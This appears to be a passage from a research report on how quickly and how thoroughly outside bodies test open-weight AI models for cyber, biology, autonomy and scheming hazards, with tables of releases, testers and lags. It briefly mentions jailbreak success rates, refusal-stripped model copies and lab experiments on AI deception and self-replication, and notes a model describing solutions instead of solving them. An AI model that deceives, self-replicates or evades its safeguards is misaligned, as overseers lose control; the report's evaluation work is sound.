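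The best public evidence on GLM-5.3's autonomy comes from Z.ai. The model scored 39.8 on PostTrainBench, which tests how well a model can improve another model through further training, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2. The benchmark directly measures AI research ability, but no outsider seems to have checked the score. METR has published no time horizon for GLM-5.3. Irregular's scenarios require long, independent work, but they are hacking tasks, so they measure autonomy and hacking ability together.

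Nobody appears to have tested GLM-5.3 for dangerous capabilities in biology or chemistry. CAISI had asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions but did not grade the answers. Because the two models share a base, a properly graded test of either would have provided a good deal of evidence about the factual knowledge of both. It would have provided less evidence about their ability to give practical help over many steps, since that is the kind of work where post-training improved GLM-5.3 the most in coding and hacking.

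GLM-5.3 therefore gets a single-hazard grade even though six outside bodies tested it, while Kimi K2.5 gets a provisional multi-hazard grade on the basis of one broad evaluation.

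## Releases for which no serious outside test was found

No outside test of dangerous capabilities was found for Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, Meta's Llama 4, Mistral Large 3, or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and K3.1 Pro. A later GLM version, GLM-5.3, had six outside testers. The table gives the best outside test found for each release, and also covers Alibaba's Qwen models and several developers outside the main six. Where no dated release notice was found, another document limits the possible release date. For example, a blog post from April 2026 discusses GLM-5.1, so Z.ai must have released it by the end of that month.

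| Release | Release date | Best outside test found | Grade | Time to 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 April 2025 | Stanford safety benchmark | Refusal-only | 610 days (87 weeks 1 day) |
| Qwen3-235B, first version | Late April 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, on smaller sizes | Multi-hazard | About 84 weeks |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | July 2025 | Meta, on the related Qwen3-Coder | Multi-hazard | 70 to 75 weeks |
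| Mistral Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | None | None found | 369 days (52 weeks 5 days) |
| Qwen3-Max (service only) | By 31 January 2026 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | At least single-hazard | At least 309 days (44 weeks 1 day) |
| GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 | By 30 April 2026 | None | None found | At least 220 days (31 weeks 3 days) |
| Kimi K2.6 | By 17 July 2026 | CAISI's safeguard results | Refusal-only | At least 142 days (20 weeks 2 days) |
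| Kimi K3.1 Pro | After 16 July 2026 | None | None found | Less than 143 days (20 weeks 3 days) |
| Later Qwen Max models, MiniMax M2.7 and M3, Amazon's Ergo, Korean and Gulf flagships | Not confirmed | None | None found | Not known |

MiniMax, Amazon and the Korean and Gulf developers are not among the six weakly tied developers, so their models do not affect coverage. Qwen3-Max does not affect it either, because Alibaba offered it only as a service.

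### What "none found" rests on

"None found" means that the model does not appear in the main testers' public lists or in the comparison tables of broad studies. None of these models was searched for separately by name, so a test by a university group or a small company could easily have been missed. The GLM-5.1 entry is especially uncertain because a Hacker News commenter cited that April blog post as evidence of a GLM model's hacking ability.

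On 6 December 2026, NIST's page of CAISI updates listed no model assessment after that of GLM-5.3. The newer posts were guidance. But the page listed only five of CAISI's six known publications on Chinese models, omitting the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that NIST had published a year earlier. It could also be missing an evaluation of Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.

Absence from METR's index is even weaker evidence. METR only occasionally evaluates models without their developers' involvement, so a missing report is expected for most releases.

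UK AISI has tested far more models than it has published results for. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says it had tested over 30 models since November 2023 and had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. Some of the models in the table could be among those tested.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's work on the subject, includes two items on hazardous capabilities, both about GLM-5.3. One ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on the group's cyber index, which implies that the index also covers other open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits. Someone must have run those other models on at least some of the benchmarks, so the index probably draws on results missing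 from the table above.

Korean models, such as LG's EXAONE and Upstage's Solar, are missing from the English-language lists, as are the main Gulf models, such as the Falcon series from Abu Dhabi. This is not strong evidence that nobody tested them. The South Korean government's institute is the most likely tester of the Korean models, and it may publish only in Korean.

### What tests of neighbouring versions suggest

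A test of one version does not count as a test of another, but it can give some evidence about what the other can do. GLM-5.2 did not take full control in any of 41 browser-engine tasks, and the earlier GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 were probably no better at building exploits. Kimi K2.6 came between K2.5, which had a broad independent evaluation, and K3, which CAISI and UK AISI tested for cyber capabilities.

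Kimi K3.1 Pro is more worrying because it is newer than any Moonshot model with a published test. K3's scores suggest only a minimum for K3.1 Pro's abilities, and the gap between the two models could be large. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit score within two months, using the same base model.

Outsiders know least about Mistral Large 3. The closest Mistral models with published results are Mixtral 8x22B, which Stanford researchers tested in 2024, and a 24-billion-parameter model in the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's 2025 study. Neither is a useful guide to Mistral Large 3, a much larger flagship model released in December 2025.

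### Llama 4 and Meta's Code World Model report

The best outside result found for Llama 4 measures how safely it answers risky requests, not how capable it is. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reproduces scores from a release of the benchmark on 2 October 2025, 180 days after Meta released the model. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.71 out of 1, where higher is safer, compared with 0.79 for the July version of Qwen3-235B, 0.48 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.93 for GPT-5.

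Meta published capability results for Llama 4 in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which is about a different model, CWM, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. To judge whether releasing CWM would add to existing risks, Meta compared it with three open-weight models already available for download, including Llama 4.

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
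|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hacking | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Cybench tasks solved, of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Hack The Box machines fully compromised, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploits for compiled programs, of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Meta developed CWM and Llama 4, so its tests of them don't count as outside testing, but the same report is an outside test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The test is multi-hazard because Meta tested all four models on biology and chemistry as well, using public benchmarks, private questions on virology and human pathogens, and tasks in designing and correcting laboratory protocols, among other tests. Meta concluded that CWM did no better than the other models. Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder in the same month as the July version of Qwen3-235B, so the two share an entry under the listing rule. The lag from release to the date on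 Meta's report, 11 May 2026, was 284 to 314 days (40 weeks 4 days to 44 weeks 6 days).

Meta had a reason to elicit its rivals' full ability because it was deciding whether to release a model of its own, as OpenAI was when it compared gpt-oss with Chinese models. But the Cybench scores Meta measured for those rivals look low. In its tests, gpt-oss-120b solved 27.5% of the tasks, even though Meta counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. In CAISI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss scored 49.5% on the same benchmark.

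The limits Meta set could explain much of the difference. Each attempt lasted at most 15 minutes, and the models had only a command line and a Python interpreter. Meta also noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described how to solve a challenge instead of solving it. Llama 4's score of 7 out of 40 probably also underestimates what a determined attacker could get from the model. Meta did not retrain any of the four models for harmful tasks, because it assumed that a typical malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for an open-weight release, since one expert can retrain a model and share the result with everyone else.

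### Shanghai AI Laboratory's second report

The Shanghai laboratory updated its 2025 study on 15 February 2026. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* fills several more gaps in outside testing. It covers 13 models, including Z.ai's GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1, Qwen3-Max and the September 2025 version of Kimi K2.

For cyber, the laboratory used PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated environments built around publicly known security flaws. The simplest 17 contain one vulnerable machine each. Seven have several machines, and in most of them the model must work out which are vulnerable. Five require it to break into one machine to reach the next, and three place a firewall in front of the target. The model has five attempts at each. If A, B, C and D are its success rates in these four groups, the overall score is:

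score = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

| Model | Single machine (A) | Several machines (B) | Chained machines (C) | Firewall (D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-Max (closed) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
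| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Kimi K2, September version | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |

GLM-4.7 exploited single machines as often as GPT-5.2 did, but fell behind when a network also contained machines it could not break into. No model completed the hardest chained attack.

The firewall results are unreliable. According to the report's text, no model passed any of the three firewall tasks, but its table shows one pass each for MiniMax-M2.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the text is right, MiniMax-M2.1's overall score drops from 0.153 to about 0.086. The scores for chained machines are also puzzling. With five tasks and all-or-nothing scoring, every score should be a multiple of 0.2, but some are not, so the laboratory must have given partial credit that is not in its formula.

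These results still count as outside tests of named versions, so each model in the table is graded at least single-hazard. The laboratory also added experiments on deception and self-replication, which would raise the grade of any model tested in them. The five areas it updated do not include biology or chemistry.

Going by Moonshot's version number, the September Kimi K2 came out on 5 September 2025, 163 days (23 weeks 2 days) before the report. Z.ai and MiniMax released GLM-4.7 and M2.1 in late December, about eight weeks before the report. The laboratory stopped adding models on 31 January 2026, and no later edition was found. GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 either came out after that date or were not tested.

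The report's coverage is also easy to overestimate. Its introduction to the models lists the Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families among those evaluated, but none of the 13 models comes from them. Only the table shows that Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 were left out.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's platform looks like the best candidate for filling the remaining gaps, since it follows 15 developers. It relies on public benchmarks, which are quick to run on a new model:

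| Domain | Benchmarks of ability | Benchmarks of safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cybench, a test of exploiting flaws, multiple-choice questions | None specific to cyber named |
| Biology | Finding errors in laboratory protocols, planning cloning experiments, reading DNA and protein sequences | Two sets of harmful biology questions |
| Chemistry | Multiple-choice questions related to chemical weapons | One set of harmful chemistry questions |
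| Loss of control | None named | An honesty test |

The platform calculates separate capability and safety scores, and uses them to identify models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. A capability score for a named version would count as a test, but *10 key insights*, Concordia AI's summary of the first edition, gives capability results by name only for the closed models o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The interactive platform may well have scores for open-weight versions. If Meta is one of the 15 developers, Llama 4's grade in the first table is probably too low.

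The platform can cover the newer releases only if Concordia AI has kept it up to date. The first edition, the only one found, covers the third quarter of 2025 and came out before any of the 2026 models existed.

The platform's scores also seem to reflect little elicitation. Its best Cybench result rose from 25% to 40% over the year, but CAISI measured GPT-5, which was also on the platform, at 73.5% in September 2025. If Concordia AI ran GPT-5 on Cybench, its setup got at most 40% from the model, little more than half of CAISI's score. The platform may be useful for following trends under a fixed setup, but a low score on it would be poor evidence that a model is safe to release.

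### Testers with ties to developers

Concordia AI also works with Z.ai, one of the developers it monitors. In November 2026, it and Z.ai published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models. Three of the guide's eight contributors are from Z.ai. The guide accompanies a broader framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai laboratory, which bases its risk reports on an earlier version of that framework. The laboratory also develops its own open-weight models, the Intern series.

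These ties do not disqualify the tests. The laboratory published GLM-4.7's scores nine months before Z.ai's guide appeared, and it placed a closed American model at the top of its cyber ranking. But the two organizations are not fully independent of each other, so another organization should also measure any GLM model that Concordia AI scores in the future.

The guide also makes Z.ai a less clear example of a weakly tied developer. Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for concern before an open-weight release than before a closed one, because the developer cannot add controls later. They leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But the guide adopts the broader framework's risk thresholds, which cover loss of control, so a developer that followed it would still have a reason to test for scheming.

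### Apertus 1.5, tested before release

Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 is much weaker than the Chinese flagships, but its developers arranged outside testing in advance. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) built it with public money and released it on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 40 times as large as the larger version.

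Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, name three outside bodies that had early access:

| Outside body | Subject | Published finding |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company | Offensive cyber | Limited usefulness, well below other common open-weight models |
| Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence department | Overall risk | No separate finding |
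| Spiez Laboratory, a federal institute for protection against weapons of mass destruction | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | No separate finding |

The developers also gave the testers copies of the models altered so that they no longer refused requests. This is a more demanding test than the one CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, which left the model's refusal training in place. It suits an open-weight release because anyone can make such a copy once the weights are out. Alongside the outside testing, the project ran an internal review that could stop the release. Its head of safety and security made a recommendation, and a single risk that was both likely and severe could have been enough to block publication.

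In their own weapons tests, Xu and colleagues found that the altered models produced realistic-looking recipes. None of the recipes they examined contained enough information to build a weapon at home or went beyond what was already on the web. But they assumed an attacker working at home, so they did not test the making of biological weapons, which needs special equipment. Whether Spiez Laboratory tested the making of biological weapons is not public.

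On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the larger Apertus model scored 56.7%, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at 57.1%. The developers say the models' limited ability is the main protection against misuse, since human-written jailbreaks worked on the smaller model 31.5% of the time.

Apertus does not earn a grade for outside testing under the rules applied to the other models. Its developers chose the testers and summarised the one published finding themselves, much as Z.ai did with its security partners for GLM-5.3. Two of the three testers also belong to the federal government that funds ETH Zurich and EPFL. Apertus still has a better record than Meta's Llama 3.1, for which the outside experts were anonymous and none of their findings were published.

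Early access of this kind is common among leading closed developers. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine bodies that tested models before release, including CAISI, UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research. The tests covered topics including biological weapons, network attacks, automated AI research and covert deception. Developers of open-weight models can also provide early access without permanently giving up control of the weights. The Apertus developers gave early copies to 15 other organizations a month before release to check that the models ran properly, and fixed faults that those organizations found.

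A model the size of the larger Apertus is easy to share, since a compressed version runs on a single graphics processor. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for Kimi K3. The developer of a very large model could instead host it for testers, but the testers would then have to trust the developer with their private test questions.

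## What the pattern shows about evaluators' capacity and priorities

Of 33 open-weight flagships from the six developers, 22 received a serious outside test, but only four to six received it within four weeks of release. The table lists all 33, including updates that replaced an earlier version. It runs to 8 December 2026, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) became the first published hazard test of that model. The table gives the lag as a range when only the month of a release or test is known. It leaves out a few older flagships, such as DeepSeek-V2, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, so a complete list could give somewhat different figures.

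| Release | Release date | First serious outside test | Lag | Hazards measured by all outside tests | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, 15 August 2024 | 107 to 136 days (15 weeks 2 days to 19 weeks 3 days) | Cyber | Single-hazard |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, 15 August 2024 | 107 to 136 days (15 weeks 2 days to 19 weeks 3 days) | Cyber | Single-hazard |
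| Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 3CB, October 2024 | 116 to 146 days (16 weeks 4 days to 20 weeks 6 days) | Cyber, autonomy | Single-hazard |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, 15 August 2024 | 23 days (3 weeks 2 days) | All four | Multi-hazard |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | None found | None | None | None found |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | September 2024 | None found | None | None | None found |
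| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | Pan and colleagues, 9 December 2024 | 81 days (11 weeks 4 days) | All four | Multi-hazard |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | METR, 12 February 2025 | 48 days (6 weeks 6 days) | Autonomy | Single-hazard |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | METR, 5 March 2025 | 44 days (6 weeks 2 days) | Autonomy, cyber | Single-hazard |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | METR, 27 June 2025 | 95 days (13 weeks 4 days) | All four | Multi-hazard |
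| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 April 2025 | None found | None | None | Refusal-only |
| Qwen3-235B | Late April 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | About 70 to 91 days (10 to 13 weeks) | All four | Multi-hazard |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | METR, 27 June 2025 | 30 days (4 weeks 2 days) | All four | Multi-hazard |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 1 to 61 days (up to 8 weeks 5 days) | Biology | Single-hazard |
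| Qwen3-235B, July version | July 2025 | OpenAI, August 2025 (probably this version) | 1 to 61 days (up to 8 weeks 5 days) | Cyber, biology and chemistry | Multi-hazard |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 40 days (5 weeks 5 days) | Cyber | Single-hazard |
| Kimi K2, September version | 5 September 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 15 February 2026 | 163 days (23 weeks 2 days) | Cyber | At least single-hazard |
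| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | None found | None | None | None found |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | None found | None | None | None found |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | METR, 19 November 2025 | 13 days (1 week 6 days) | Autonomy, cyber | Single-hazard |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | None found | None | None | None found |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | None found | None | None | None found |
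| GLM-4.7 | Late December 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 15 February 2026 | At most 56 days (8 weeks) | Cyber | At least single-hazard |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, April 2026 | 60 to 119 days (8 weeks 4 days to 17 weeks) | Cyber, biology and chemistry | Multi-hazard (provisional) |
| GLM-5 | By April 2026 | None found | None | None | None found |
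| GLM-5.1 | By April 2026 | None found | None | None | None found |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | 7 days (1 week) | Cyber | Single-hazard |
| Kimi K2.6 | By 17 July 2026 | None found | None | None | Refusal-only |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI and UK AISI, 17 July 2026 | 31 days (4 weeks 3 days) | Cyber | Single-hazard |
| Kimi K3 | Service 16 July 2026, weights 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 7 days (1 week) from service, minus 4 days from weights | Cyber | Single-hazard |
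| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | August 2026 | None found | None | None | None found |
| GLM-5.3 | Service 14 August 2026, weights 28 August | CAISI, 17 September 2026 | 34 days (4 weeks 6 days) from service, 20 days (2 weeks 6 days) from weights | Cyber | Single-hazard |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Service October 2026, weights November | AISI, 8 December 2026 | 38 to 68 days (5 weeks 3 days to 9 weeks 5 days) from service, 8 to 37 days (1 week 1 day to 5 weeks 2 days) from weights | Cyber | Single-hazard |

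The figures below use a lag of 31 days for GLM-5.2, which may be too long. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on 25 June, nine days after the release, that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had tested the model on investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Discovering vulnerabilities is part of offensive cyber, so that work would qualify if the companies described their methods.

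### Coverage and median lag

The next table measures time from the service date and groups DeepSeek-V3 with the 2025 models. The medians are Kaplan-Meier estimates, which include the untested releases.

| List | Releases | Tested at all | Within four weeks | Within eight weeks | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagships | 33 | 22 (67%) | 4 to 6 (12 to 18%) | 11 to 14 (33 to 42%) | 81 to 95 days (11 weeks 4 days to 13 weeks 4 days) |
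| 2024 releases | 7 | 5 (71%) | 1 (14%) | 1 (14%) | 107 to 136 days (15 weeks 2 days to 19 weeks 3 days) |
| 2025 releases | 16 | 11 (69%) | 1 to 3 (6 to 19%) | 6 to 8 (38 to 50%) | 48 to 61 days (6 weeks 6 days to 8 weeks 5 days) |
| 2026 releases | 10 | 6 (60%) | 2 (20%) | 4 or 5 (40 to 50%) | 38 to 68 days (5 weeks 3 days to 9 weeks 5 days) |
| Strongest open-weight models | 10 | 10 (100%) | 4 (40%) | 9 or 10 (90 to 100%) | 30 days (4 weeks 2 days) |

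If the untested releases are left out, the median for all flagships falls to between 42 and 59 days.

Testing seems to have become faster since 2024, but with only seven releases from that year, the difference could be chance. The medians for 2025 and 2026 are also fragile, because in both years the share of releases still untested barely falls to one half before a long gap without new tests. One more untested release in 2025 would raise that year's median to at least 70 days.

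Small changes to the counting rules have modest effects on the results. Leaving out four minor DeepSeek updates (V3-0324, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp and the August V4 Pro) raises overall coverage to 21 of 29 releases, or 72%. Counting from the date the weights were released raises the number of 2026 releases tested within four weeks to three or four of ten. Including the early security-company work on GLM-5.2 adds one more and shortens the median time to testing for the strongest models to 23 days.

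The list of strongest models makes a much bigger difference. It includes Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, R1 and R1-0528, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The list is based largely on evaluators' own tests, so its 100% coverage means little. If DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 were each the strongest for a few weeks before V4 Pro appeared, coverage would be 10 of 13.

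### Four possible explanations

The gaps could have several causes, and each should leave different traces in the table.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Testers skip models when releases cluster, and their fastest tests are narrow |
| Deliberate choice | Testers start with the highest-ranked Chinese model and favour cyber over biology |
| Difficult access | The largest models and those launched only to partners wait longest |
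| Withheld results | Publication stops after an official order, while testers outside government continue |

### Staff, money and computing

CAISI has little money for its duties. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to expand the centre, puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million appropriation and part of a $10 million loan spread over two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the appropriation, which it says is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is roughly $80 to $90 million.

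UK AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. If the ratio between the two institutes' total staff also holds for technical roles, CAISI has around 30. That is plausible for its budget. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if it were all spent on technical staff.

IFP, which is arguing for a larger CAISI budget, estimates that a minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year. That version could run core tests on new American and foreign models for critical risks, including cyber risks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A version able to carry out all of CAISI's tasks would cost $84 million. By that estimate, CAISI can't afford even the minimal version. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027, partly for rapid testing and evaluations of Chinese models. FedScoop reported that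 Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million in Congress but withdrew the amendment, saying it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need.

Hosting very large models adds to the cost, but probably less than staff do. Renting the 64 AI processors that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 would cost about $43,000 a week, assuming a price of $4 per processor-hour. IFP's cost model sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $1 million a year in a $15 million budget. A week with K3 would use about 4% of that computing budget. CAISI could afford this for several flagship models a year, but a university group might not be able to afford it even once.

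An open-weight model can be cheaper to test than a closed one once someone is hosting it. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. For Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. These figures exclude staff time.

### Does the record fit a shortage of capacity?

Outside testing left gaps in April 2026, when several major models came out close together. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the same month. Z.ai had also released GLM-5.1 by then. CAISI tested V4 Pro within a week of its release but ran only part of the one hacking benchmark it used, and no public capability test of GLM-5.1 has turned up. On 8 May, METR still had no time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

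The prediction that faster tests would be narrower also holds. The four fastest first tests, published 7, 7, 13 and 23 days after release, each covered a single hazard. No test covering multiple hazards appeared less than 43 days after a release.

But CAISI also skipped models in quieter months. It published no evaluation of a Chinese model in the 140 days between 12 December 2025 and 1 May 2026, although Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January. It also did not go back to evaluate GLM-5.1, which makes a temporary rush a less convincing explanation for skipping it.

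UK AISI's record is stronger evidence that funding isn't the whole explanation. It has almost six times CAISI's funding but took 84 days to publish results on V4 Pro, compared with CAISI's seven. The two institutes published their GLM-5.2 results on the same day. UK AISI's larger budget also pays for work on closed models, safeguards and alignment, so the comparison reflects how much of its capacity goes to open-weight models more than its total capacity.

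There is also no overall shortage of cyber testers, since five outside bodies published cyber work on GLM-5.3. If one of them had tested Kimi K2.6 instead, readers would have learned more about the models as a group but had fewer checks on the GLM-5.3 results.

### What the evaluators choose to test

CAISI's stated priorities explain its choice of models better than its budget does. A presentation by NIST (2026) describes a programme called "Rapid-fire Evaluation of PRC Frontier Models" (PRC is the People's Republic of China) and lists tracking US competition with China among the centre's focus areas. NIST's list of CAISI publications contains several assessments of Chinese models but none of a Meta or Mistral flagship.

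Coverage by developer shows the same preference, except that DeepSeek released many updates that nobody tested:

| Developer | Flagships | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 4 | 4 |
| Moonshot AI | 7 | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | 2 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 6 |
| Mistral | 3 | 1 |

Since the start of 2025, Meta and Mistral have each had one flagship on the list, and neither model received a serious outside test. Llama 4 disappointed some users, so evaluators may have thought it wasn't worth testing. They may have skipped Mistral Large 3 because it came neither from China nor from a leading closed developer.

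UK AISI says it chooses models that are likely to lead in cyber capabilities, as it did with GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. METR gives some priority to assessing autonomy risk, but it also tests models to answer research questions or out of curiosity. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

Outside evaluators clearly prefer to test for cyber capabilities, and this preference has grown. For each domain, the next table counts the releases with at least one outside capability test. We assume that the Shanghai laboratory tested every model in its 2025 study in every domain.

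| Year of release | Releases | Cyber | Biology or chemistry | Autonomy | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2025 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 2026 | 10 | 6 | 1 (provisional) | 0 | 0 |

The Shanghai laboratory ran most of the non-cyber tests. CAISI and UK AISI have published no biological capability score for any of the 33 releases.

CAISI's mandate doesn't explain the missing biology results, because NIST names biosecurity as a risk for the centre to focus on, alongside cybersecurity and chemical weapons. The government's AI Action Plan also calls for the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models, but specifically for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. This might explain why CAISI's early reports gave censorship so much space.

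Practical differences between the two fields probably matter more. A program can check whether an exploit works, but judging biological advice often takes specialists, and publishing detailed results could help someone do harm. IFP expects CAISI to develop weapons tests with other agencies that have the expertise. The NIST presentation describes such a task force, which CAISI chairs, with members from the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. One of its goals is to pass findings to national security partners, so there may be biology results that the public never sees.

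### Access was rarely the main obstacle

Size does not seem to have kept models from being tested. The largest, V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion), each had published test results seven days after release. Coverage of the smaller models is mixed.

Access affects what testers can do. Kimi K3's hosting limited the choice of tests, and Z.ai's partner-only launch of GLM-5.3 probably delayed outside testers by two weeks. University groups have often had to pick models that fit their own hardware. But these limits don't explain why no evaluator published a test of Llama 4 or Mistral Large 3 in the year or more after anyone could download them.

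### Results that officials may have withheld

In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says the pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), a Republican senator asked two White House officials to let the centre publish where possible. According to the letter, the order, signed on 2 June, requires a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

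CAISI published results on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between 17 July and 17 September, so the table doesn't show a complete halt. Officials may have lifted the pause by mid-July or exempted Chinese models from it. The nine days between finishing and publishing the GLM-5.2 assessment could reflect a clearance process, but ordinary editing could take as long.

The period after GLM-5.3 fits better. On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research. On 6 December, 80 days after the GLM-5.3 report, NIST still listed no newer model assessment, and UK AISI had done the first test of Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own. However, the centre had lost staff and had no permanent leader, so it may simply have tested less.

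METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind, so official secrecy can't explain why it added no Chinese model in the months after Kimi K2 Thinking. Limited capacity and METR's own priorities are likelier reasons.

Withholding could mean that true coverage is much higher than 67%, and 100% is possible.

### Closed Western models

The same testers give some idea of how fast they work on closed models.

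| Tester | Model and release | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview (closed), 7 April 2026 | At most 7 days (1 week) |
| UK AISI | GPT-5.5 (closed), April 2026 | At most about 5 weeks |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7 days (1 week) |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 31 days (4 weeks 3 days) |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 38 to 68 days (5 weeks 3 days to 9 weeks 5 days) |
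| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | 84 days (12 weeks) |
| METR | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November 2025 | 13 days (1 week 6 days) |
| METR | Opus 4.5 (closed), November 2025 | 19 to 48 days (2 weeks 5 days to 6 weeks 6 days) |
| METR | Mythos Preview (closed), 7 April 2026 | 31 days (4 weeks 3 days) |
| METR | GPT-5.2 (closed), December 2025 | 35 to 65 days (5 weeks to 9 weeks 2 days) |

UK AISI was generally faster with closed models. Willison (2026) had linked to its Mythos Preview results by 14 April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covered its GPT-5.5 results by early May. AISI notes that Anthropic gave it access to Mythos Preview before deployment, which gave it a head start. Kimi K3 is the exception among the Chinese models. METR was faster with Kimi K2 Thinking than with the three closed models in the table, so a model's origin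 doesn't seem to slow METR once it decides to test.

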